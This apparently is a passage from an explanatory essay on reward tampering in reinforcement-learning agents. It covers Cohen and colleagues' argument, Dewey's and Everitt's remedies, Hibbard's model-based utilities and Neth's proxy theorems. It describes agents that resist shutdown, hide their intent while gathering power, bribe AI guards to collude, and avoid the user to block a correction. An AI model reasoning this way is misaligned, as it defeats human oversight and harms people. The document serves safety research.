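Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to fill this gap in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that good reasoning will tend to lead an agent to tampering if it has to work out what its rewards are about. Cohen explains the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

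Imagine a magic box with a screen that shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Engineers want an agent to make the world better, so they point a camera at the screen, and software passes the number to the agent as its reward. The number is always right, so the agent can't exploit errors in the measure. But the number still has to travel from the screen to the agent through physical equipment.

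Two models now fit the agent's experience equally well. In the distal model, its reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, its reward equals the number the camera records. These numbers have always been the same, so no amount of past data can favour either model.

The agent can test the distal model against the proximal one by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, because the program treats whatever signal arrives over the wire as reward. This refutes the distal model. No such experiment could refute the proximal model, because every reward the agent receives arrives through the equipment. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that if people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied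 them, and "no observation can refute that".

One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the engineers would have to tell it through another signal, such as a button that marks a reward as false. The proximal model then needs only a small change, so that reward equals the number the camera records unless someone has pressed the button. He thought that repeating such moves might eventually make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignored it, and said he would like people to study the idea.

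The same reasoning applies without a magic box. In one of Cohen's examples, a chatbot learns that it has done well when a user says something like "perfect, that's great". It might aim to help the user, or it might aim to have the microphone pick up those words, which it could do by interfering with the microphone.

The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in Hear This Idea:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
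2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out treating the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. It can test the difference cheaply.
5. If it has a wide enough range of actions, it can probably find some way to gain lasting control of its reward, even against human opposition.
6. If a contest with a less capable opponent is winnable, it will probably win.

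Together, the first four imply that the agent runs the experiment and adopts the proximal model, and the last two imply that it then seizes power.

The third assumption seems to matter most in the first part of the argument, and Cohen accepts that it can fail. An agent that has only played chess would find "I get reward for winning" much simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. But an agent that does varied work in the real world needs to know about cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model takes little extra effort to represent.

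The agent's planning horizon matters just as much. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera's view would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is true, and running a conclusive test means giving up one step's reward. An agent that gives the proximal model a 1% chance gains from testing if it cares about more than 151 steps. If it gives the model only a one in a billion chance, it must care about roughly 1.5 billion steps. An agent that cares about only five steps won't test unless it thinks the proximal model is at least 37.5% likely. A strong initial bias or a short horizon can therefore block the argument at this point, even for a very intelligent agent.

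The first assumption is also questionable. Cohen defends it with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent must spend the first few rounds of each game learning what earns points, so he concludes that it must be trying to get reward. Other researchers deny that training has to produce agents that aim at reward. If they are right, an agent could understand where its rewards came from without wanting to control them.

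### Protecting the reward

The danger comes from what the agent would do to keep the camera covered, more than from covering it. A long-lived reward maximiser acts to get high rewards in future years as well as now, and people who found their camera covered would presumably switch the agent off.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion by changing one assumption. Their first four agents were immortal, so using the delusion box posed no risk to them. When they let the environment rewrite an agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent could still give itself a perfect reward on every step, but only as long as its code survived. In a simple case where the only alternative program was a "simpleton" that always did the same thing, they argued that the optimal reward maximiser would behave exactly like an agent whose only goal was survival. It could also keep watch for threats, because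 it only has to falsify the part of its observations that contains the reward and can leave the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau contrast this with human drug users, who lose some of their ability to reason and perceive the world.

Survival could require a great deal of energy and materials. In Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of a comet defence. If it raised the agent's chance of a million years of perfect reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, a reward maximiser would build it. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no better use for the resources, and its objective gives it no reason to leave them for anyone else. But people need energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the paper's conclusion as a competition for natural resources that a sufficiently advanced agent would win.

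This part of the argument depends on the last two assumptions. Cohen thinks the claim about winning is clear enough, and that an agent with enough ways to act would have the chance to take over. But neither claim follows from the point about cameras. An agent could be certain that its reward was just a number on a wire and still have no realistic way to defend the wire against everyone who might cut it.

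Bengio and colleagues consider what such an agent would do while it was still too weak to win. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. When the cub becomes an adult grizzly and realises how strong it is, it can take the fish and has no reason to do the tricks. The trainer can't rely on years of good behaviour, because the bear behaved well when it had no alternative.

Bengio and colleagues argue that even if an AI never had the chance to tamper with its reward during training, it could later work out that all its past successes had one thing in common, a high value in a particular place in the computer's memory. For a reward maximiser, they say, this would be the correct generalisation. Tampering would also bring more reward than obeying, because the agent would get the maximum at every step, including steps when it had no request to satisfy or couldn't satisfy the one it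 had. Because people might notice, the best plan would include preventing a shutdown, as well as keeping the electricity on and replacing worn-out parts. This might require control over much of human society and its infrastructure. Until the agent had that control, it would do better to hide its intention and gather power.

Waiting to tamper can be an agent's best plan. Suppose an agent expects to run for 1,000 steps, earning 0.6 per step for honest work or 1 per step after successful tampering. If people catch it when it starts tampering, they shut it down immediately and it earns nothing more. An attempt now has a 50% chance of success, but after 100 steps of acquiring skills and access, the chance would be 95%. Tampering now therefore earns an expected 500, and honest work throughout earns 600. Working honestly for 100 steps and then tampering earns an expected 915.

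| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 |
| Tamper now | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |
| Work honestly for 100 steps, then tamper | 60 + 0.95 × 900 = 915 |

The agent works honestly for 100 steps, during which its work looks the same as that of an agent that will never tamper. The threat of shutdown, like the penalty for muting the leak alarm, rules out a clumsy attempt but makes concealment worthwhile. If the agent knew that its chance of tampering successfully would never exceed 50%, it would work honestly to the end.

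Using other AI systems as guards might not help if they also maximise reward. Cohen imagines a very advanced agent that offers to secure maximum reward for its guards too, as long as they don't raise the alarm. As reward maximisers, they would have no reason to decline. When an interviewer proposed giving a second agent the opposite goal, so that each would block the other, Cohen thought the balance would collapse as soon as either gained an advantage. His argument about bribery applies only to guards that would take over their rewards if they could, so it isn't an objection to human guards or to systems built on a different principle.

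### Whether the agent would simply stop

The obvious objection is that an agent that can edit its own memory has little reason to take over the world, because there seems to be nothing left to do once its reward is at its maximum. Aslanides's agent behaves this way: after reaching the tile, it stops doing anything useful but does not damage the maze.

Cohen's interviewers raised a version of this objection in Hear This Idea. They asked whether an agent clever enough to build a comet defence couldn't just change its own code. Cohen replied that changing a memory cell would bring high reward only while the computer kept running. An agent that did nothing else would expect people to shut it down, perhaps the next day, so the change alone would be a poor way to get high long-term reward. The agent might well edit its memory, but it would also have to secure the computer. One interviewer thought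 the easy hack should then come first. Cohen answered that a hack that people could detect would put all the later rewards at risk, so a far-sighted agent would hold off.

Another suggestion was that the agent could erase its memories of every disappointing reward. Cohen couldn't think of a model of the world that fitted the agent's past data and on which this would increase reward. The agent chooses actions based on the future rewards it now predicts, and forgetting a low reward doesn't raise any of them.

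Cohen's reply works for an agent that has a long horizon and understands that people can turn it off. Aslanides's agent planned only six steps ahead, in a maze where nothing threatened its reward, so its idleness is weak evidence of how a far-sighted agent would behave among people. But Cohen's reply gives no reason to expect a short-sighted agent to do more than edit its memory and sit there. He says that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't try to take over, and he doubts that his argument extends to moderately capable agents, because people would shut them down if they did anything that looked bad.

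A better reason for doubt is that a takeover is itself risky. Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments their survival agent will stop exploring altogether once it believes that a certain action might get its code deleted. An agent with a secure and generous reward might be just as cautious. If honest work in the example above earned 0.95 per step instead of 0.6, it would earn 950 over the 1,000 steps. Waiting 100 steps and then tampering would also earn 950 (95 + 855), so the agent would gain nothing by tampering unless its chance of success rose above 95%. But if adequate work already earns 0.95, the designers have only the remaining 0.05 to reward better work.

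## The case that an objective can be tied to the world

A reward maximiser tampers with its sensor because it values a future by the numbers it expects to receive there, whatever produces them. Instead of trying to guard the sensor, several researchers have proposed making the agent judge every possible future by the standard it holds now. Swapping that standard for an easier one would earn the agent high scores later, but those scores don't affect its present decision. A mother who refuses a pill that would make her forget her son reasons in the same way.

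### Judging the future by the present standard

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, which is not what people want from them. His alternative is the *observation-utility maximiser*. Let h be a complete history of the agent's dealings with the world, meaning everything it does and observes, and let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now. To value the action, a reward maximiser adds up, over every history that might follow,

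P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)

where r₁ to r_m are the rewards that arrive during the history. An observation-utility maximiser adds up

P(h | a) × U(h)

where U is a utility function that gives each history a score. The agent applies U itself while it compares plans. The rewards in the other formula come from whatever equipment is running at the time, even if the agent has tampered with it by then.

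*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that makes its scoring rule return 1 in every situation. Suppose ten games remain, each win is worth 1, and the agent expects to win six if it doesn't type the command. If it does, every position would score 1, so suppose it would play carelessly and win none.

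| | Play on | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the agent would receive | 6 | 10 |
| Value by the U it holds now | 6 | 0 |

The reward maximiser types the command, while the observation-utility maximiser plays chess. The observation-utility maximiser can predict that it would give itself full marks after the change, but it doesn't choose its actions by those marks.

What the formula guarantees depends on the choice of U. If U is the sum of the rewards in the history, the two formulas are identical. If U depends only on whether a pattern appears in the observations, the agent can counterfeit the pattern, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did with its delusion box. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that U can also take the agent's actions into account, so that "saw a clean room" scores differently from "covered the camera, then saw a clean room". But then the designers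 need a U that accounts for every way of covering a camera.

Dewey also allowed for designers who don't know the right U. His agent holds a set of candidate utility functions and weights each one according to what it observes. Researchers are still working out the mathematics of agents that score whole histories. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) deal with the case where some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which some people interpret as a chance that the agent dies.

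### Whether the agent would rewrite its own goals

Using the present standard isn't quite enough to keep the chess agent from typing the command. It must also predict how the command would change its play. Everitt, Filan and colleagues separate the two requirements by defining three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It values the command at 10 and types it.
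- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts that it would play badly after the change. It values the command at 0.
- An *ignorant* agent also uses its present utility function, but evaluates the future as if it would go on playing as it does now. It expects six wins whether or not it types the command, so it might type it by accident.

They prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best plan by its own standard, every later version it creates will also act optimally by that standard. Bill Hibbard had proved something weaker in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent never rewrites itself, but only because he assumed it would need a strict gain to do so. The later theorem holds however the agent breaks ties, so its agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

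The proof allows the agent to make any modification at any moment, but it also relies on the strong assumption that the agent always knows exactly what each modification would do. A real machine would have to learn this, possibly by damaging itself.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues also list problems that arise when a realistic agent preserves its first utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the agent could still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

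### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to find where an incentive to tamper comes from. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can want to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of its actions to a reward. The incentive may not exist even when there is such a chain, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another.

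Their running example is a *gridworld*, a small simulated world of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_diamond should be 1 and θ_rock should be −1, but the two values start out swapped by mistake. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. Each number also has its own tile, and stepping on it flips that number's sign. The user is counting on the agent neither to avoid the user's tile nor to step on the other two.

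The diagram contains two routes from an early action to a later reward:

action → where the rocks and diamonds are → reward

action → the reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to earn reward by moving diamonds, but it can also increase its reward by changing the reward function. An ordinary reward maximiser sets the reward values for rocks and diamonds to 1, then collects both.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* closes the route through the reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Call the state of the world at step t S_t and the reward function in force then Θ_t. An ordinary agent at step 1 tries to maximise

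R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

A current-reward-function agent tries to maximise

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

The agent predicts where its plans would lead and scores each predicted state with the current reward function. That function was in place before the agent chose its action, so the agent can't influence it. The agent can still change Θ₂, but Θ₂ no longer appears in the sum.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the method in an earlier gridworld, where the reward function correctly favoured diamonds at the start. Words on the grid described the reward function, and the agent could push them. Rocks outnumbered diamonds, and an ordinary agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks earned reward instead. The current-reward-function agent left the word alone. The ordinary agent earned more reward but collected far fewer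 diamonds.

The test shows that a learning program can implement the method. The agent learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds, and the current wording determined which it maximised. But the designers had told the agent where in the world its reward function was and how to read it. They expected most algorithms that plan with a model of the world to be fairly easy to convert, and those that learn without one to be harder.

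### Preserving the reward function or ignoring changes to it

An agent that always uses its current reward function can work against itself. It may push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction that changes its reward function, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish a "TI-considering" agent, which takes such changes into account when it plans, from a "TI-ignoring" agent, which doesn't (TI stands for time-inconsistency). Here they are called the *preserving* and the *indifferent* agent.

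Suppose the gridworld has one diamond and two rocks, all within reach. Both agents start with the mistaken reward function, which gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The preserving agent predicts that if it meets the user, its later self will bring in the diamond, which is worth −1 under its current reward function. If it avoids the user, it can bring in both rocks, worth 2, so it walks around the user. The indifferent agent plans as if it would follow its current reward function to the end, so it expects 2 on either route and has no reason to detour. It walks past the user, receives the correction and then collects the diamond.

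| | Brings in | Score by its final reward function | Score the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Preserving agent | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Indifferent agent | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

By the user's standard, the preserving agent does worse than the agent that rewrote its rewards. Preserving its goal also counts as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it stops the correction the user was relying on. Cutting the route through the reward function removes the agent's reason to choose an easier goal, but an agent that foresees its future behaviour still has a reason to keep the goal it started with.

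The indifferent agent is essentially the ignorant agent from the chess example. Ignoring the effects of a change was a hazard there because the agent might wreck its own utility function without noticing any loss, but the same indifference lets the user correct it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. An indifferent agent may know that its reward function will change and still choose actions by considering what would follow if it didn't, so its indifference doesn't require a false belief.

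Some ordinary algorithms may preserve their reward functions, or be indifferent to changes in them, without anyone having planned it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the agent will make the best choices afterwards, may be indifferent. They suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the choices the agent goes on to make, may preserve their reward functions.

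An indifferent agent has no reason to seek out the user. This limit doesn't show in the gridworld because the user is in the agent's way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would collect rocks until somebody reached it. A *direct learning* agent would go to the user, because it treats the user's intended reward function as a fixed fact that it doesn't know, and the user's messages as evidence about that fact. It can't change the fact, so its only reason to influence the messages is to make them more informative.

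That reason can still lead to trouble. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The designers must also specify how the user's messages relate to what the user wants, because the agent never sees the intended rewards and can't learn the relation from data. If the designers specify this relation incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

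A variant avoids the need to write down that relation. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It predicts that the user would have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. But it may ignore a correction the user actually makes if the user wouldn't have made that correction under the harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these agents with indifference, so that the agent doesn't try to stop people from switching off the learning process if it goes wrong.

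### Scoring the inferred state of the world

None of this protects the sensors. An agent can keep its reward function intact and still feed it a false picture. Hibbard's answer in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to score the state of the world that the agent infers, not what it observes. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then matches a description in its utility function, such as "John Smith is healthy", to a variable in the model. It scores a history by

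u(h) = the sum over possible hidden states z of P(z | h) × u(h, z)

where P(z | h) is the probability, according to its model, that the world is in state z. Finding the right variable in a learned model is a difficulty of its own, which Hibbard assumes away.

In one of his examples, the world contains a true-or-false variable s that is reset at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the new value of s. With its sensor working, it predicts s correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so its average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also switch on a device that replaces its observations with any values it chooses. If it leaves the device on, it loses track of s and is right half the time. An agent whose utility depended on matching the *observed* value could instead have the device show whatever it had just guessed.

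| | Sensor working | Device on |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on what it observes | 0.875 | 1 |
| Scored on the inferred value of s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent scored on the inferred value leaves the device off, because its model includes the device. Under that model, a reading the agent has written itself carries no information about s.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent never observes one variable directly but can track it using two others that it does observe. At each step there is a 1% chance that the sequence departs from its usual pattern. An agent that blinded itself could keep guessing from memory. Its guesses would be almost perfect at first, but after a hundred steps it would be right only about two-thirds of the time, and eventually it would do no better than chance.

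In both examples, the agent keeps observing because it needs information to act well. Hibbard acknowledges that if the world were deterministic, an agent with an accurate model would have no use for further observations and wouldn't value them. The same should hold for an agent that can do nothing about its concern. If the householder who wants a dry floor can't repair the leak or limit the damage, his utility is the same with the alarm on or off, and he might mute it if doing so took no effort. Hibbard's agent has no reason to deceive itself, but it values accurate information only when that information can help it act.

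Everitt and colleagues point out another condition, that the agent and its reward function share a camera. Covering it then also deprives the agent of information it may need. If each has its own camera, an ordinary agent can cover the reward function's and still see.

They illustrate sensor tampering with a version of the gridworld in which the agent sees only four tiles at a time. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which stay there as it moves. An ordinary agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. A reward function based on the agent's whole history could prevent this by rewarding the agent only if it took one step up, one step to the right and then stopped. That is the best route to the real diamond, but designers who knew it could program the route directly.

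Everitt and colleagues prefer to develop Hibbard's idea by having the reward function read the agent's *belief state*, its internal summary of what it has done and seen. The agent saw the real tiles before it taped anything over them, and the fakes come off if it tries to add a fifth. A model trained to predict future observations therefore predicts better if it keeps track of where the real diamond is. If the reward function can read that part of the model, the agent gets no reward for the fake diamonds.

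However, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose a model represents "90% likely to be in state 1, 10% in state 2" as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order. The same reward function would now encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world has changed. An agent that takes this into account may have an incentive to freeze its model, while an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to interfere. Even with a stable model, the reward function may wrongly count some belief states as success. The agent could then earn reward by getting into those states without getting the user a diamond, which would be gaming rather than tampering.

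### Refusing the drug

Hibbard took the idea partly from his own motives. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he writes that he wants his dogs to be well, so he avoids delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are. He judges their condition through a mental model built from his observations, and he wants the model to be accurate because he wants to look after them.

He gives a different example in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that addiction would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him. Since he values these things now, he counts that future as bad, however satisfied the addict might be.

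Hibbard offers this as support for model-based utility functions, but it more directly illustrates the present-standard argument. An agent whose utility depended only on observations could refuse the drug for the same reason, as long as it judged the future by its present utility function. Hibbard had noted that his theorem about self-modification isn't specific to model-based agents. The dogs are the better example of why someone would keep their sensors working.

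The drug example also shows that a person can use the present-standard rule without being able to rely on it. Hibbard reports what keeps him from taking methamphetamine, but many people who value their health and families become addicted anyway. An ideal agent always acts on its evaluation of the future, but people don't always do so, and a trained machine might not either.

### Reward as evidence about value

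Hibbard's agent needs someone to describe what it should value. Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* lets the agent learn this from reward. Without restrictions, their chess agent loses on purpose while its reward sensor is fixed at 1, so that it can conclude that losing is good.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have the agent compare two probabilities for each state s that an action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will *see* reward r, given everything it knows about its sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that the state is *worth* r, given the agent's current beliefs about what people value. If the sensor works, these should agree. The agent may take an action only if they agree for every state the action might produce.

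The chess agent's plan makes a reward of 1 certain, so B is 1, but C is only 1/3, the probability the agent now assigns to losing being good. The rule therefore forbids the plan. The rule still allows the agent to lose with a working sensor, but the agent expects a loss to be worth less than a neutral position, so it no longer loses on purpose.

The restriction works because it stops the agent from choosing what the evidence will show. With a working sensor, the agent expects a 1/3 chance of becoming certain that losing is good and a 2/3 chance of becoming certain that it is bad, so on average its belief that losing is good stays at 1/3. With the stuck sensor, it could know in advance that this belief would rise to 1. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't affect whether someone thinks there is milk, though seeing the milk should.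 Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while looking would break this rule.

The principle comes from earlier work on agents that learn their values. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when such agents have a motive to influence their own learning and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

Everitt and Hutter's agent also has no incentive to resist learning. A simpler agent would maximise its best guess about human values at each step. It would then have an incentive to make its later selves act on the same guess, and might remove its own ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead judges an action by the beliefs it will hold after seeing the reward, so better information helps it.

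In Everitt and Hutter's twenty-state test, the restricted agent could usually choose only states with an accurate sensor. It had based its beliefs about value on two states that the programmers guaranteed were free of delusion. Nobody had to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor in the agent's internal code, which makes the method attractive in practice. But it can let through some false readings, such as those from a sensor stuck at 0 in a neutral position, where the agent expected 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter argue that the agent gains nothing from such a fault and is unlikely to cause it.

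Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences to later work. The proof also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is working. They sketch how to arrange this if there are finitely many possible rewards and utility functions, but they don't know how much error the method can tolerate.

### What the designs assume

Each of these designs specifies how an agent chooses between plans. The theorems show what follows if an agent chooses that way, but they don't show that training would produce such an agent. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to turn their principles into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

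Everitt and colleagues' results about the reward function also require it to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward function must also score states of the world and not its own future contents. For the preserving agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts. Everitt and colleagues expect these conditions to fail to some extent in many settings.

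Hibbard's approach depends on the agent having an accurate model of the world. In his example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard thinks agents with such poor models would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is a fair reply for gross errors, but a model could be good enough for everyday work and still misrepresent the one variable the utility function depends on. He also concedes that no proof can fully constrain a physical machine, because the machine may make mistakes or other agents may corrupt it.

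Finally, the designs don't specify what the standard should be. Everitt and colleagues say that removing the incentive to tamper doesn't provide a good reward function. Even without that incentive, a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach would pour it down the drain.

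## The case that every measurable aim fails if pushed far enough

Some writers explain the wasted bleach and the covered camera by arguing that any measure leaves out some of what people care about, and that anyone who pursues the measure hard enough will take resources away from whatever it leaves out. On this view, removing a signal is the extreme case, in which the measure leaves out the whole concern.

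### The things a measure leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes. A person wants more of each attribute, but resources are limited. They represent this limit with a cost function that rises whenever any attribute rises, and only states below a certain cost are possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person's utility depends on all the attributes, but her robot is given a proxy that depends on only some of them. The robot changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible. They assume nothing else about the route it takes.

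The example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of user engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Each of the four gets a score, and utility is the sum of the scores. No score can fall below 0, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The service starts with a simple chronological ranking, which does well on diversity and well-being.

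| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| On the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

These scores are illustrative, but utility followed the same pattern when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example. It rose, levelled off and then fell quickly, and it ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

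Their first theorem explains the two zeros. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Suppose diversity were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue. That would raise the proxy, which includes revenue but not diversity, so the state would not be final.

The theorem doesn't establish that the final state is bad. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where the final state is the best one possible. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Minimizing x is right because giving up a unit of x allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

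The proof also requires that neglecting one thing always leaves more for the others, which is often untrue. A factory that stops maintaining its machines will soon produce less, so a factory that maximises output will keep maintaining them even if nobody rewards maintenance. The things at risk are those people value but which contribute nothing to the measure.

### When the losses outweigh the gains

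Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when the neglect does harm, using a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of utility, the set of states that meet the cost limit and reach at least that level, ignoring the attributes' lowest values, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less utility than the last, or costs more.

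They prove that unlimited damage is guaranteed if and only if Compactness holds. When it does, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth tests the condition on a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. Value is x + y, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a value of 6.64. A planner who can measure only happiness will maximise x. If she starts at (3, 3), she can at first raise x without lowering y, but once she reaches the limit, she can raise x further only by lowering y.

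| Happiness x | Beauty y | Value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The planner gives up two units of beauty to gain the last quarter unit of happiness. She ends near (4.25, 0), worse off than when she began. If she had started at (2, 2), worth 4, she would have ended in the same place and been slightly better off than at the start, though stopping at (4, 2) would have been better still.

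Neth's first criticism is that compactness is too weak a condition, because it holds in this world and so doesn't distinguish between these two starts. The theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted feature can fall far enough. Here beauty can't fall below 0, so the planner who started at (2, 2) avoids harm.

Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some level, then every state within the cost limit has at least that much utility, and the set of such states is unbounded. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, doesn't change how states are ranked. The planner starting at (3, 3) still ends up worse off, but Compactness no longer holds.

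Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Together with the theorem about omitted features, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it eventually leaves things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the planner starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and fails at (2, 2), so it correctly distinguishes the two cases. Both conditions depend only on how states rank, so compressing the scale to between 0 and 1 doesn't affect them.

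Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A good settlement wouldn't leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. Actual Balance rests on the thought that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so stripping it of everything unmeasured would be a loss.

The argument depends mostly on Actual Balance, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Actual Balance is the assumption that a world without the omitted feature would be worse than the present one, and the theorem shows that a maximiser will reach such a world whatever route it takes. The argument is persuasive for a school that already teaches well and is about to reward only test scores, but much less so for a famine relief agency that counts only the calories it delivers. The people the agency serves may be near (2, 2), where pushing a crude measure to the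 limit is still better than doing nothing. The results also concern the long run and don't establish how soon the decline begins.

Neth measures the loss from following the proxy in two ways. The *ideal* loss is the gap between the best state and the one the proxy leads to, about 2.40 in this example. It is the most utility that anyone should give up to learn the true utility function and maximise that instead. The *actual* loss compares the final state with the starting one. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, when starting from (2, 2).

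Neth concludes that decision theory is hard to apply. A utility function broad enough to capture everything that matters is usually too complicated to write down, and a narrow one is liable to fail. Requiring only that an agent's preferences be consistent doesn't help, because an agent can consistently pursue a terrible aim.

### A reading that rises by itself

Neth's planner values happiness for its own sake, so her measure is at least part of her concern, unlike the reading on an alarm or a camera. The theorem about omitted features still applies to such readings, because its proof only requires that the proxy rise with the features it includes. As Neth points out, the theorem therefore covers a case in which the true value is x and the proxy is y.

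The same numbers can represent the removal of a signal, although this arithmetic is not Neth's. Let x be how dry a house is, and let y be a reading that the agent can raise without touching the house. The cost limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 as before. From (3, 3), the agent first raises the reading to 3.58 without making the house any less dry. Every further increase in the reading takes money from the plumbing, until x is 0 and y is near 4.25. Dryness, which is the concern, has then fallen from 3 to 0, and it would also have fallen to 0 from a start at (2, 2). No house that starts even slightly dry gains from this process, because Actual Balance holds at every such start.

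The result assumes that the reading can always go higher, but many readings have a limit, as when an alarm is already silent. If the reading stops at 4, an agent starting from (3, 3) has to let x drop to 2 to afford the full reading, and then has no other use for the money that keeps x at 2. Muting an alarm usually costs far less, so the damage comes from neglect, not from spending the repair budget on muting.

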